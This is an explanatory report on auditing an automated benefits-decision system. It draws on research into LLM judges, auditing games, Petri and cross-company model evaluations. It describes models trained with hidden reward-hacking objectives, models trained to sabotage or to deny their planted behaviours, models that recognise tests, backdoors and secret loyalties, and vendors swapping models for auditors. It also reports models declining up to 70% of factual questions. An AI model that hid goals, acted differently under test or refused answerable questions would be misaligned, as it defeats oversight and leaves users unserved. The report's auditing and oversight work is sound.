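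*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting presumption determines who has to prove what. The invented vendor is allowed at most 200 wrong decisions, or 2%. Because the whole range lies above 2%, the agency can reject the presumption that the vendor complied. If the range had been 1% to 4%, the agency could not have proved a breach and the vendor could not have proved compliance, so the contract should state which of them bears the burden of proof.

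If the agency needs only the error rate, it can get it more cheaply by having caseworkers reread a random sample of decisions. If they reread 1,000 from the month and found 5.1% of them wrong, the margin would be about 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 points using the review AI and its 1,000 test files. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbot answers, where none of the seven models they tested as judges beat using the human labels directly. On an easier benchmark, a model did. But the agency can reuse its test set for as long as the two rates stay the same, whereas caseworkers would have to reread a new sample each month. Rereading would also find only about 50 wrongly decided claims, compared with the 405 that the review AI flags.

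### Decisions that both systems accept

The roughly 100 wrong decisions without a flag are shared misses, and staff who check only the 880 flags will never see them. Even if those staff became very good at telling real errors from false flags, they would still learn nothing about the detection rate on live decisions.

Caseworkers test the review AI's detection rate by checking a random sample of passed files each month. If the rate really is 80%, about 1.1% of the 9,120 passed decisions should be wrong. If caseworkers instead found errors in 4% of the sample, that would imply that the AI had missed about 365 errors. Since it caught 405, its live detection rate would be only 53%. The sample has to be random because an official who picked suspicious-looking files would miss the faults that look normal to everyone.

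*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model that checked AI agents handling customers' transactions. The model caught about a fifth of the known kinds of failure, and it flagged nothing in one batch of live conversations. With no flags, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true failure rate. The paper concludes that only independent human data can put any limit on that rate.

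A second AI is a poor substitute for the human sample because it may share the first one's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Its subtitle describes the decision models as cheaper, faster and "wrong in the same places".

### Evidence on language models as judges

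*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI review of US food benefits. It assumes that the AI finds 80% of detectable errors and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they review, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. Because both rates are assumptions, an agency cannot use them to predict how its own model will perform.

Measured agreement with people varies widely between tasks. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tested models on scoring the accuracy of answers, people agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.801, and the models that the study classed as human-like scored between 0.781 and 0.816. Legal material has given weaker results:

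- *AppellateGen* (2026) had four legal experts check a model's grading of 50 generated appeal judgments. On the predicted outcome, kappa was 0.452, which the paper generously calls substantial.
- In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged explanations of European human rights cases. They reached at best fair agreement (a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4) with one expert, over just 30 documents.
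- *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) used the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. Grades from a language model differed substantially from those of human examiners.

These samples are small, and better models than those from 2025 are now available. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a model that marks factual answers as well as a person can judge legal reasoning equally well.

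A high agreement rate can also hide a high false-flag rate. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a model grading answers about statutes agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. The paper's counts imply that the model caught about 97% of the wrong answers and wrongly rejected 15% of the correct ones. If 5% of live decisions were wrong, a reviewer with those rates would raise roughly three false flags for every correct one. The grading model was also given the official answer, which a review AI checking benefit claims would not have.

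### Sensitivity to wording and order

Changing a model's instructions can affect its error rates as much as replacing the model would. When Afane and colleagues told GPT 5.2 to withhold a decision if facts were missing, its accuracy rose from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89% on both kinds of case when it was made to list the legal requirements, check each against the facts and then review its own work. Wording that helps with one kind of file may do little for another. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, changing the text around the question raised one model's accuracy by 10.7 points on answers to chemistry questions and by 1.0 point on a set of health answers.

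A model can also give different verdicts on the same question. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly put the same questions to GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and found that its verdict differed from its usual one in 0% to 46% of runs, depending on the question. Recent models are more consistent. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent each of 439 comparisons twice to five language models from 2026, which changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts.

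The best-known problem used to be that an AI judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the options. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four models on pairs of answers, showing them each pair in both orders. Their first verdict was right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the order made no difference, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did, which is no better than chance. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models judged legal disputes, and reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials.

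In the latest comparison, Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 in 100 of the 2026 language models' verdicts, beyond those that would change if the test were simply repeated. The figures for two older models were 37 and 21. But emotional tone and invented citations swayed the new models about as much as the old ones. For a typical decision model, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut accuracy from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole fall.

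These experiments mostly compare two answers, while a review AI reads one file at a time, so the percentages don't apply to it. The risks probably still apply, because claimants write angry letters and the documents in a case file come in some order. The agency can rerun part of its test set with the documents shuffled, and with a claimant's statement rewritten to change the tone but not the facts. If a file's verdict changes, the file should go to a caseworker.

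Lukassen and colleagues also added notes to answers stating the writer's supposed identity, such as female or refugee. These notes changed no more of the decision models' verdicts than a neutral note did. The researchers warn against treating this as proof of fairness, because names and dialect reveal identity in real text. The agency's false-flag rates for each claimant group, measured on real files, are better evidence.

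### Planted faults and real ones

The main objection to this kind of calibration is that the people who plant the faults also choose them, and they tend to choose tidy errors they can imagine, one per file. Afane and colleagues concede that their incomplete cases are tidier than real ones, in which evidence may be ambiguous, accounts may conflict and people may dispute which facts matter. The detection rate for planted faults may therefore be higher than the rate for real ones.

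Overturned appeals can also be used to test the review AI, and nobody designed the errors in them. Those errors also got past the vendor's checks, as does every wrong decision that reaches a claimant. In the invented test, the review AI flags 92 of the 100 planted faults but only 68 of the 100 overturned appeals. The lower figure is expected because the review AI's misses are modestly correlated with the vendor's. With a detection rate of 68%, the corrected error rate becomes 6.0%, still within the range of 3% to 7%. The estimated number of missed errors changes much more, from about 100 to about 190. An agency that wants to know how many claimants it is failing should report both figures.

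Appeals also have gaps. Hardly anyone appeals against being paid too much, so appeals include almost no wrong awards, and in Michigan most people with wrong fraud findings never appealed. Some appeals succeed because the claimant brings new evidence. The original decision in those cases may have been right on the evidence then on file, so the blind caseworkers have to remove them. Planted faults can fill the gaps in the appeals, and the random sample of passed decisions can reveal faults that neither source contains. In the agency's table, the review AI detects decisions made without evidence least often. If most live errors were of this kind, its detection rate would be 52%, and the same 880 flags would imply an error rate of about 8%.

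### When to calibrate again

Correcting results with old error rates can do more harm than leaving them uncorrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small language models on biology questions, with other models judging their answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it about 13 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with the same calibration for both models made Gemma 3 appear 33 points behind, with a 95% range that excluded any lead.

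The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The formula divides by the judge's detection rate minus its false-flag rate, which was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the rates. On mathematics questions, where the judge's rates for the two models were not clearly different, the shared correction still made a near tie appear, falsely but with high confidence, to be a 9-point deficit.

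For a benefits agency, the equivalent mistake would be to keep using the old rates after the vendor releases a new version. Suppose the new version makes just as many errors, but subtler ones, and the review AI now detects only 60% of them. It would flag about 780 decisions instead of 880. Using the old rates, the agency would calculate an error rate of 3.7% and wrongly conclude that the vendor's system had improved.

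Fiedler got better results from PPI++, a method that starts with people's verdicts on the system's own answers and uses the AI's verdicts to refine them. If the AI is a poor judge, the method gives its verdicts little weight. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also studies methods that make better use of the same human labels. However, on biology, PPI++ found the right leader but overstated the lead about threefold. It also needs a labelled sample with the same mix of errors as the live decisions. The agency's test set, in which 20% of decisions are wrong, would be unsuitable. With 200 flags for 200 errors, the basic version of the method would apply no correction and report 8.8%.

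When the agency replaces the review AI or rewrites its instructions, it can retest it on the same 1,000 files without new work by caseworkers. When the vendor releases a new version of its system, caseworkers have to determine the correct answers for a new batch of decisions from that version. A change in the statute also requires new answers, because some decisions that were correct under the old law will be wrong under the new one.

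## Running the check, and what AI auditors have found so far

The hypothetical agency's review AI has read all 10,000 decisions from the month and flagged 880 for caseworkers. This review can identify individual claimants whose cases need attention, but it covers only situations that arose that month. The agency therefore also re-decides a random sample of claims, submits matched pairs of test files, searches for types of claims that the vendor's system handles badly, and tests its findings on new cases.

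*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* distinguishes retrospective audits, which examine past behaviour, from prospective audits, which can try hypothetical cases. Re-deciding real claims is a retrospective audit, while running the test files is a prospective one. The test files can therefore cover a claimant who changes jobs on the 20th even if nobody did so last month.

### Re-deciding a random sample

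The agency draws the sample from its own list of decision letters after the month ends, so the vendor cannot take extra care over the chosen claims. The review AI decides each claim from the statute and the file, without seeing the vendor's decision. Caseworkers settle every disagreement and reread some of the claims on which the two systems agree, to catch errors that both systems made.

The size of the sample depends on what the agency wants to prove. Suppose it wants to show that wrong refusals make up less than 0.1% of decisions. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of finding none in n random claims would be 0.999^n. The agency needs enough claims to bring that chance down to 5%:

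n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 claims with no wrong refusals would therefore be enough at 95% confidence, if the reviewer catches every wrong refusal. If the true error rate is 0.1% and the reviewer catches only 80% of wrong refusals, it would find them in 0.08% of claims. The agency would then need ln(0.05) / ln(0.9992), or about 3,740 claims.

A lower detection rate further raises the number of claims needed. The review AI caught 68% of the errors in overturned appeals, and at that rate the check would need about 4,400 claims. It caught 52% of the decisions made without necessary evidence, and at that rate the check would need about 5,760. These figures assume that the AI catches errors at the same rates when it decides claims blind, which the agency can check on its existing test set.

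The AI still saves a lot of labour. Caseworkers would need 1,500 hours to redo 3,000 claims by hand. If the AI re-decided 3,740 claims and wrongly disputed 5% of them, caseworkers would spend about 94 hours reviewing those disputes, plus time rereading claims on which the systems agree.

One wrong refusal in the sample would not disprove the 0.1% figure, but the agency would then need a sample of about 4,740 claims with no other wrong refusals to support it, even if the reviewer made no mistakes. The agency should fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding claims until the result looks good may get that result by luck.

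The invented vendor falls far short of this standard. About 5% of its decisions are wrong, so a random sample of 100 would probably contain several errors. The calculation becomes useful once the vendor says it has fixed a fault and the agency wants evidence that the fault is now rare.

### Matched pairs

The invented statute does not mention country of birth, so a matched pair of applications that differ only in that fact should get the same decision. Suppose the agency sends 1,000 such pairs and gets these results:

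| | Foreign-born version approved | Foreign-born version refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Native-born version approved** | 600 | 60 |
| **Native-born version refused** | 25 | 315 |

In 915 pairs, both versions received the same decision, so those pairs give no sign of which version the system favours. McNemar's test uses only the other 85. If country of birth made no difference, each of the 85 would be equally likely to go either way, and about 42 or 43 would fall on each side. The test measures how far the two counts, b = 60 and c = 25, depart from an even split:

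χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 35² / 85 ≈ 14.4

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.015% of the time (p ≈ 0.00015). The system refuses the foreign-born version 3.5 percentage points more often, with a 95% range of about 1.7 to 5.3 points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the agency had compared the same refusal rates, 37.5% and 34.0%, in two unrelated groups of 1,000 claims each, p would have been about 0.10 and the agency could not have ruled out chance.

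Some mismatches may be random, and the agency can measure how often this happens by sending identical files twice. If 5% of those files received different decisions, randomness would account for about 25 mismatches in each direction, leaving 35 extra refusals of the foreign-born version. McNemar's test allows for this randomness, since random mismatches should occur equally in both directions.

The contract allows 300 pairs a month, so sending 1,000 takes four months. The agency can pool the results only if the vendor leaves the system unchanged during that time. With only one month's pairs, the test would miss a difference of this size almost half the time.

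Matched pairs can also miss discrimination that works through facts the test doesn't change. Real foreign-born claimants may submit translated payslips or have gaps in their employment records. A system that handles either badly would still pass a test that changes only the country of birth. The agency also needs pairs that differ only in the language of the payslip, and it still has to compare error rates on real claims.

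### Searching for hard cases and confirming the findings

A random sample contains few unusual claims, and matched pairs test only the facts someone thought to change. In an adaptive search, the review AI uses each result to choose the next test. Suppose it finds that three of the wrong refusals in the random sample went to people who had just started a job. It then drafts test files with different start dates and kinds of evidence. The results suggest that when an employer's letter states a monthly salary, the vendor's system counts a full month's pay, even if the claimant started on the 20th.

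The agency's engineers can run this search on the vendor's machines, as the contract allows, and save the monthly allowance of test files for confirming what they find.

The search cannot measure how common a fault is, because it targets cases where errors are likely. It also produces false leads. If the AI tests 40 harmless patterns, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, there is an 87% chance that at least one will.

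The agency therefore writes down the suspected fault and the result it expects before testing it on new files. It sends 60 applications through the ordinary channel, all from eligible claimants who started a job late in the month. If the system refuses 41 of them, when its usual error rate would produce about three refusals, the fault is almost certainly real. The agency then searches the logs for real claims that fit the pattern, and caseworkers reread them all.

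### The 2025 auditing game

The closest published experience comes from AI developers, who have people and AI agents look for unwanted behaviour in language models. They test their methods with auditing games, in which one team trains a fault into a model and other teams try to identify it. These games apply the planted-fault method to a whole model instead of a case file.

Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective involved reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to API access, which allowed it only to send requests and receive replies, did not.

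One team's failure in one game is weak evidence that black-box access is never enough. It also doesn't show how much access to the weights helps apart from access to the training data. Repeating the game with the same people would not help, because they now know the answer.

### Automated auditing agents

An AI agent can play the same game many times, starting each time without knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes three such agents. The first investigated a model freely, using conversation, data analysis and tools for inspecting the model's internals. It solved the 2025 game in 13% of runs. Because it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the game while developing the agent, so both figures may be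 higher than the agent would achieve on an unfamiliar model.

The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

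The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the agents seem far better at testing for a specific fault than at finding faults without being told what to look for. This supports giving a review AI specific claims to check.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of games. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used two training methods to plant each behaviour and two to discourage the model from admitting to it, which produced 56 models. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses about the planted behaviour after each investigation. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any guess correct. The researchers ran every combination of model and tools 16 times.

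The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best added tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internals helped with some models but did worse than the best black-box tools.

That result may be consistent with the outcome of the 2025 game. Anthropic found that searching the training data was one of the keys to winning the game, and none of the tools in *AuditBench* searched training data. Some of the black-box tools also need more control over a model than many interfaces allow, such as the ability to write the first words of its reply.

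How the behaviour was planted mattered as much as the tools. Success averaged 51.3% on the easiest kind of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It averaged 22.2% on the hardest kind, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. No tool raised the agent's score on that kind by more than 2.1 points. A benefits system trained on past decisions has also learned from examples, so the lower figure may be the better guide, although the comparison is loose.

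One planted behaviour resembles discrimination. The model gave only positive feedback to users who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. When a tool made the model write the users' messages as well as its own replies, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. An auditor using matched pairs has the same difficulty, because they must first think of which fact to vary.

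More tools did not always improve an audit. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent received summaries of earlier test conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. The invented agency should therefore measure whether giving its review AI the vendor's design documents helps it find more faults, since the extra material could distract it.

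*AuditBench* does not measure false accusations, because the agent could make ten guesses without penalty. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included innocent models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. Two harmless models are also too few to show that false accusations are rare, since a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

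### Petri and its judges

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free auditing tool that uses two models. An auditor model runs a scenario with the model under test, often simulating both the user and the software around it. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deceiving users. People write the scenarios because Anthropic found that current models were poor at inventing realistic ones.

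Anthropic first ran the tool on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Five models from three developers each served as auditor and judge, in all 25 combinations, giving 2,775 scores for every model tested. As a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, but agreed more closely with those judges about other companies' models. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, underrated concerning behaviour in general. A single judge's scores for the same transcripts also varied between runs, with correlations of about 0.75 to 0.85.

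Auditor models also made basic mistakes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the model it was testing in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed request to a tool in about 30%.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 scenarios and used auditors from two developers and judges from three, so each model received 1,086 scores. Anthropic also tried to make the scenarios more realistic, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

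In May 2026, Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The handover coincided with version 3.0. According to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish can now run tests with a product's real standing instructions and surrounding software. This brings Petri closer to auditing a system that people use, rather than a bare model. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor similar material for tests of coding assistants. Its score for how hard the tests were to tell from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

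### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each company used the other's API, with some external safety filters relaxed. The companies are rivals, so their interests were opposed, as in an adversarial audit, but they had agreed to the exercise and shared their results before publication.

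*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. A version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals acted as the auditor, and Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. OpenAI's o3 often scored as well as or better than Anthropic's models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users cause harm. Claude's scores therefore did not always favour Claude models, but this does not rule out a smaller bias.

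The choice of auditor affected the result. When Claude Sonnet 4 investigated each model 50 times without prepared scenarios, o3 no longer looked better than the Claude 4 models.

Anthropic's test software, designed for Claude, caused another problem because it handled requests to outside tools differently from OpenAI's own interface. This is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. In scenarios about deception and self-preservation, the auditor often failed to set up the situation properly and the judge lost track of the effects of the model's actions. Bowman and colleagues did not publish scores for those scenarios.

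OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automatic grader. Another test reused prompts that people had written to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so it could miss weaknesses specific to Claude.

The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some sets of factual questions. A system can avoid wrong answers this way without being very useful. Similarly, a benefits system that refers every difficult claim to staff could have a low error rate, so the agency should count referrals separately.

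Both companies warned against precise comparisons. The exercise is better evidence that an outside tester can find real problems than it is that either company's models were safer.

### Government tests of vendors' models

State institutes also test commercial models. NIST reports that the American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Their engineers and subject specialists had limited time with the model, ran separate but complementary tests, and gave OpenAI the findings before the release.

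Anthropic reports that Britain's institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, later used a pre-release version of Petri, an automated auditor, when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. A public body was therefore checking a vendor's model with a tool the same vendor had built. Anthropic had built Petri on the institute's own testing framework and later published the code, so outsiders can at least examine how it works.

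The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has evaluated Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. A government has no commercial reason to go easy on a foreign competitor's product, but it may have political reasons to judge it harshly. Readers of such a comparison also need to know which model graded the answers, because GPT-5's scores in the Petri tests suggest that an American grader could favour an American model from its own family, even if nobody intended it to.

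### What carries over to a benefits system

Nearly all of this work tests general language models, but a decision system also includes data feeds, fixed rules, software that writes letters, and staff who can override a result. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction errors" for wrong conclusions drawn from treating one part of a system as the whole. For example, if Robodebt had used a language model that read payslips perfectly, an audit of that model alone would not have found the averaging formula.

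Little research has been published on auditing whole systems. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents found by late 2024, including duplicates. Only 58 dealt with audits of how an AI system's parts work together or with their surroundings. Of these, nearly two-thirds proposed a method without applying an existing one, and three (5.2%) concerned public services.

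Success rates from auditing games therefore should not be used to predict how well a benefits audit would work. A benefits audit is easier in some ways. Most claims have a right answer under the statute, whereas a judge using Petri has to decide what counts as misaligned behaviour. The agency also knows which claims it wants to test and holds thousands of real decisions.

In other ways, checking a benefits system is harder than auditing a chatbot. An auditor can question a chatbot and follow up on a strange reply, but a benefits system may return only a decision and a standard letter. The most successful tools in *AuditBench* would be useless on such a system. The agency also has to measure an absolute error rate, because its contract sets a limit of 200 wrong decisions a month. But Anthropic advises using Petri's scores mainly to compare models, because the scores depend on which scenarios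 the testers chose.

The practical lessons carry over better. The agency should run its adaptive search several times from the beginning, because a single run may get stuck on the wrong idea. Test files should be in the format the vendor's system expects, or formatting failures may look like wrong decisions. When the review AI judges something vague, such as whether a refusal letter is clear, a second judge from another model family can reveal a bias in the first. Caseworkers should read the evidence behind each finding, as OpenAI had to do with its grader's mistakes.

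The hypothetical agency can also hold its own auditing game. The vendor already keeps old versions of its system in working order, and agrees to let an outside engineer alter copies of one. The engineer plants a different fault in each of ten copies, such as ignoring the youngest child in large households, and leaves five copies unchanged. The review team receives all 15 in random order and has to report what, if anything, is wrong with each. If it finds six of the ten faults, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still runs from about 26% to 88%. The unchanged copies show how often the team reports a fault that isn't there.

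## Tying the result to the system people actually face

The checks so far show how the vendor's system behaves while the invented agency is examining it. The system claimants face day to day can differ. The vendor may have updated or replaced the model since the check, or the system may behave differently when someone tests it. Someone may also have edited the records the agency reads, or left things out of them.

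### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that passed its tests by behaving differently in them. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

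Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference between the test results of Volkswagen's cars and their emissions on the road, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. Volkswagen at first denied using software to cheat the tests, then admitted it in September 2015. That month, the EPA announced that it would screen for such software in its regular oversight. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for destroying documents about the scheme, according to the US Department of Justice.

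Measurements in ordinary use exposed the problem with the cars. Checking that the cars on the road ran the same software as the cars in the laboratory would not have exposed it, because the software was the same. For a benefits agency, the equivalent of a road test is the random sample of real claims that it decides again after the decision letters have gone out.

The agency can then compare the system's error rate on real decisions with its error rate on the test files. Suppose caseworkers find 51 errors in 1,000 real decisions, while the system gets only 8 of 400 test files wrong. If the true error rates were equal, a gap this large would appear only about 1% of the time. This comparison assumes that the test files are about as difficult as real claims. If they are harder, as some of the invented agency's are, the system's better score on them is even more suspicious.

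### Models that recognise a test

Unlike Volkswagen's software, which was designed to detect tests, language models can often tell a test from real use without anyone intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.50 would be guessing. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

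These scores measure how well a model recognises tests when asked directly. They do not show that it notices tests unprompted or changes its behaviour when it does. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on unprompted recognition if the models answered honestly, an assumption they did not test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), however, cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

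A model that decides benefit claims processes forms and payslips, which may contain fewer clues that it is being tested than a chat does. This would need to be measured, since the experiments covered chats and coding sessions. A system of fixed rules, like Michigan's, cannot recognise a test unless someone programs it to.

### Hidden loyalties

Someone may also have planted a behaviour that the agency's tests don't reveal. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) examines this danger in the models that governments use. The mildest form it describes is a systematic political slant, which standard evaluations can detect fairly easily. Basic backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, are already technically feasible. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would work towards an outsider's goals in many situations without a trigger. Banerjee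 and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but may acquire them soon.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours cannot be detected by any efficient test. Later work has narrowed the problem. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers behaviours that enter a model only through the labels on corrupted training examples, which covers most of the backdoors studied in language models. He shows that a defender can work out what triggers the behaviour if they can inspect the whole model and have as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, though those examples may be difficult to obtain. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues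 (2024) prove that, for some tasks, a defender can remove a planted behaviour without detecting it first.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four defences, all of which they consider underdeveloped: securing the developer's computers, auditing the training data, testing the finished model, and monitoring what it does in use. Monitoring is easier for a benefits agency than for most users of AI, because the statute defines the right decision. Approving someone whose income is over the limit is wrong whether the cause was a bug or a bribe, and the agency can correct the decision without knowing which it was.

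Random samples often miss rare cases. If a corrupt insider had arranged five wrongful approvals among the month's 10,000 decisions, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them only 41% of the time. The agency's rule-checking program does better here because it recomputes the income test for every claim.

The state's own review AI could also have a planted behaviour. The state can hold a downloaded model's weights without knowing everything the model has learned. This is another reason to keep the rule-checking program and the caseworkers' monthly sample, neither of which depends on that model.

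### Substituted models

A vendor may change its model for ordinary reasons, such as to make an urgent repair or run it more cheaply, but it may also want to deceive. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions "fairwashing", in which a provider uses a biased model for the public and an unbiased one for the auditor.

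The best measurements of substitution come from a much shadier market, the unofficial resale of access to commercial language models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services from three resellers with questions designed to reveal which model was answering. Eleven (46%) failed the identity test, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. On one set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

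These rates should not be applied to government vendors. Of the 17 resellers the researchers identified, 15 were individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity, whereas a benefits vendor has a contract and a reputation to lose. Two of the study's warnings do apply. A service that passes an identity test today may use a different model next month, and answers that match a known model are evidence that the service uses that model, but not proof.

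Outside tests of this kind are improving. *KBF* (2026) reports a method that caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. A provider that sends only some requests to another model is harder to catch. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) caught this 85% of the time on average when the other model handled 30% of requests. That average covers only pairs of models that were different enough to tell apart.

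Even honest providers of the same model can return different answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that undocumented settings change a model's answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model and found detectable differences in 14, which they attribute to technical choices such as how much each provider had compressed the model.

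All these methods work on free text. A system that returns only a decision and a standard letter reveals much less. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, simulated auditors that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing. The agency therefore needs evidence from the vendor's machines.

### A published fingerprint

The easiest evidence to produce is a fingerprint of the audited model, made with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one weight in the model produces a completely different string, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string.

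On the day of the audit, the vendor computes a cryptographic hash, a short string derived from the system's files, while the agency's engineers watch. The agency then publishes the hash. Months later, the engineers can compute it again from the files on the vendor's machines. If the two hashes match, the files are the same. The vendor keeps its trade secrets because nobody can work back from the hash to the model's weights.

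The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects a decision, including the rule, the settings, any standing instructions to a language model and the surrounding software. A fingerprint of the model alone would not change if the vendor started averaging income over a quarter before passing it to the model.

Computing a fingerprint takes minutes at most, and software companies have routinely used the technique for decades. But a matching fingerprint proves only that a stored file is the audited one, not that the vendor used that file to decide a particular claim or that the audited model was any good. Volkswagen's cars would have had matching fingerprints in the laboratory and on the road, because the same software behaved differently when it detected a test.

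### Replaying logged decisions

The agency can test whether the stored file produced the real decisions by running a sample of them again. It draws 500 decisions at random from its own list of letters and compares the logged inputs with the applications it holds. Its engineers then check the fingerprint of the audited version, run the 500 claims through it on the vendor's machines, and compare the results with the letters that claimants received.

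Suppose the system is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Any mismatch then needs an explanation, such as an official's recorded decision to override the system. Let q be the share of cases that another model decided, and c the share of those cases in which it changed the outcome. A random decision fails to match with probability q·c, so the chance that n replays reveal at least one mismatch is:

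1 − (1 − q·c)^n

Suppose another model decided 20% of cases and changed 5% of those outcomes. Then q·c would be 1%, and 500 replays would expose the other model with probability 1 − 0.99^500, or 99%. If it decided only 2% of cases, the probability would fall to 39%.

| Cases another model decided | Outcomes changed among 10,000 | Chance that 500 replays expose it | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
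|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 99% | 299 |
| 5% | 25 | 71% | 1,197 |
| 2% | 10 | 39% | 2,995 |

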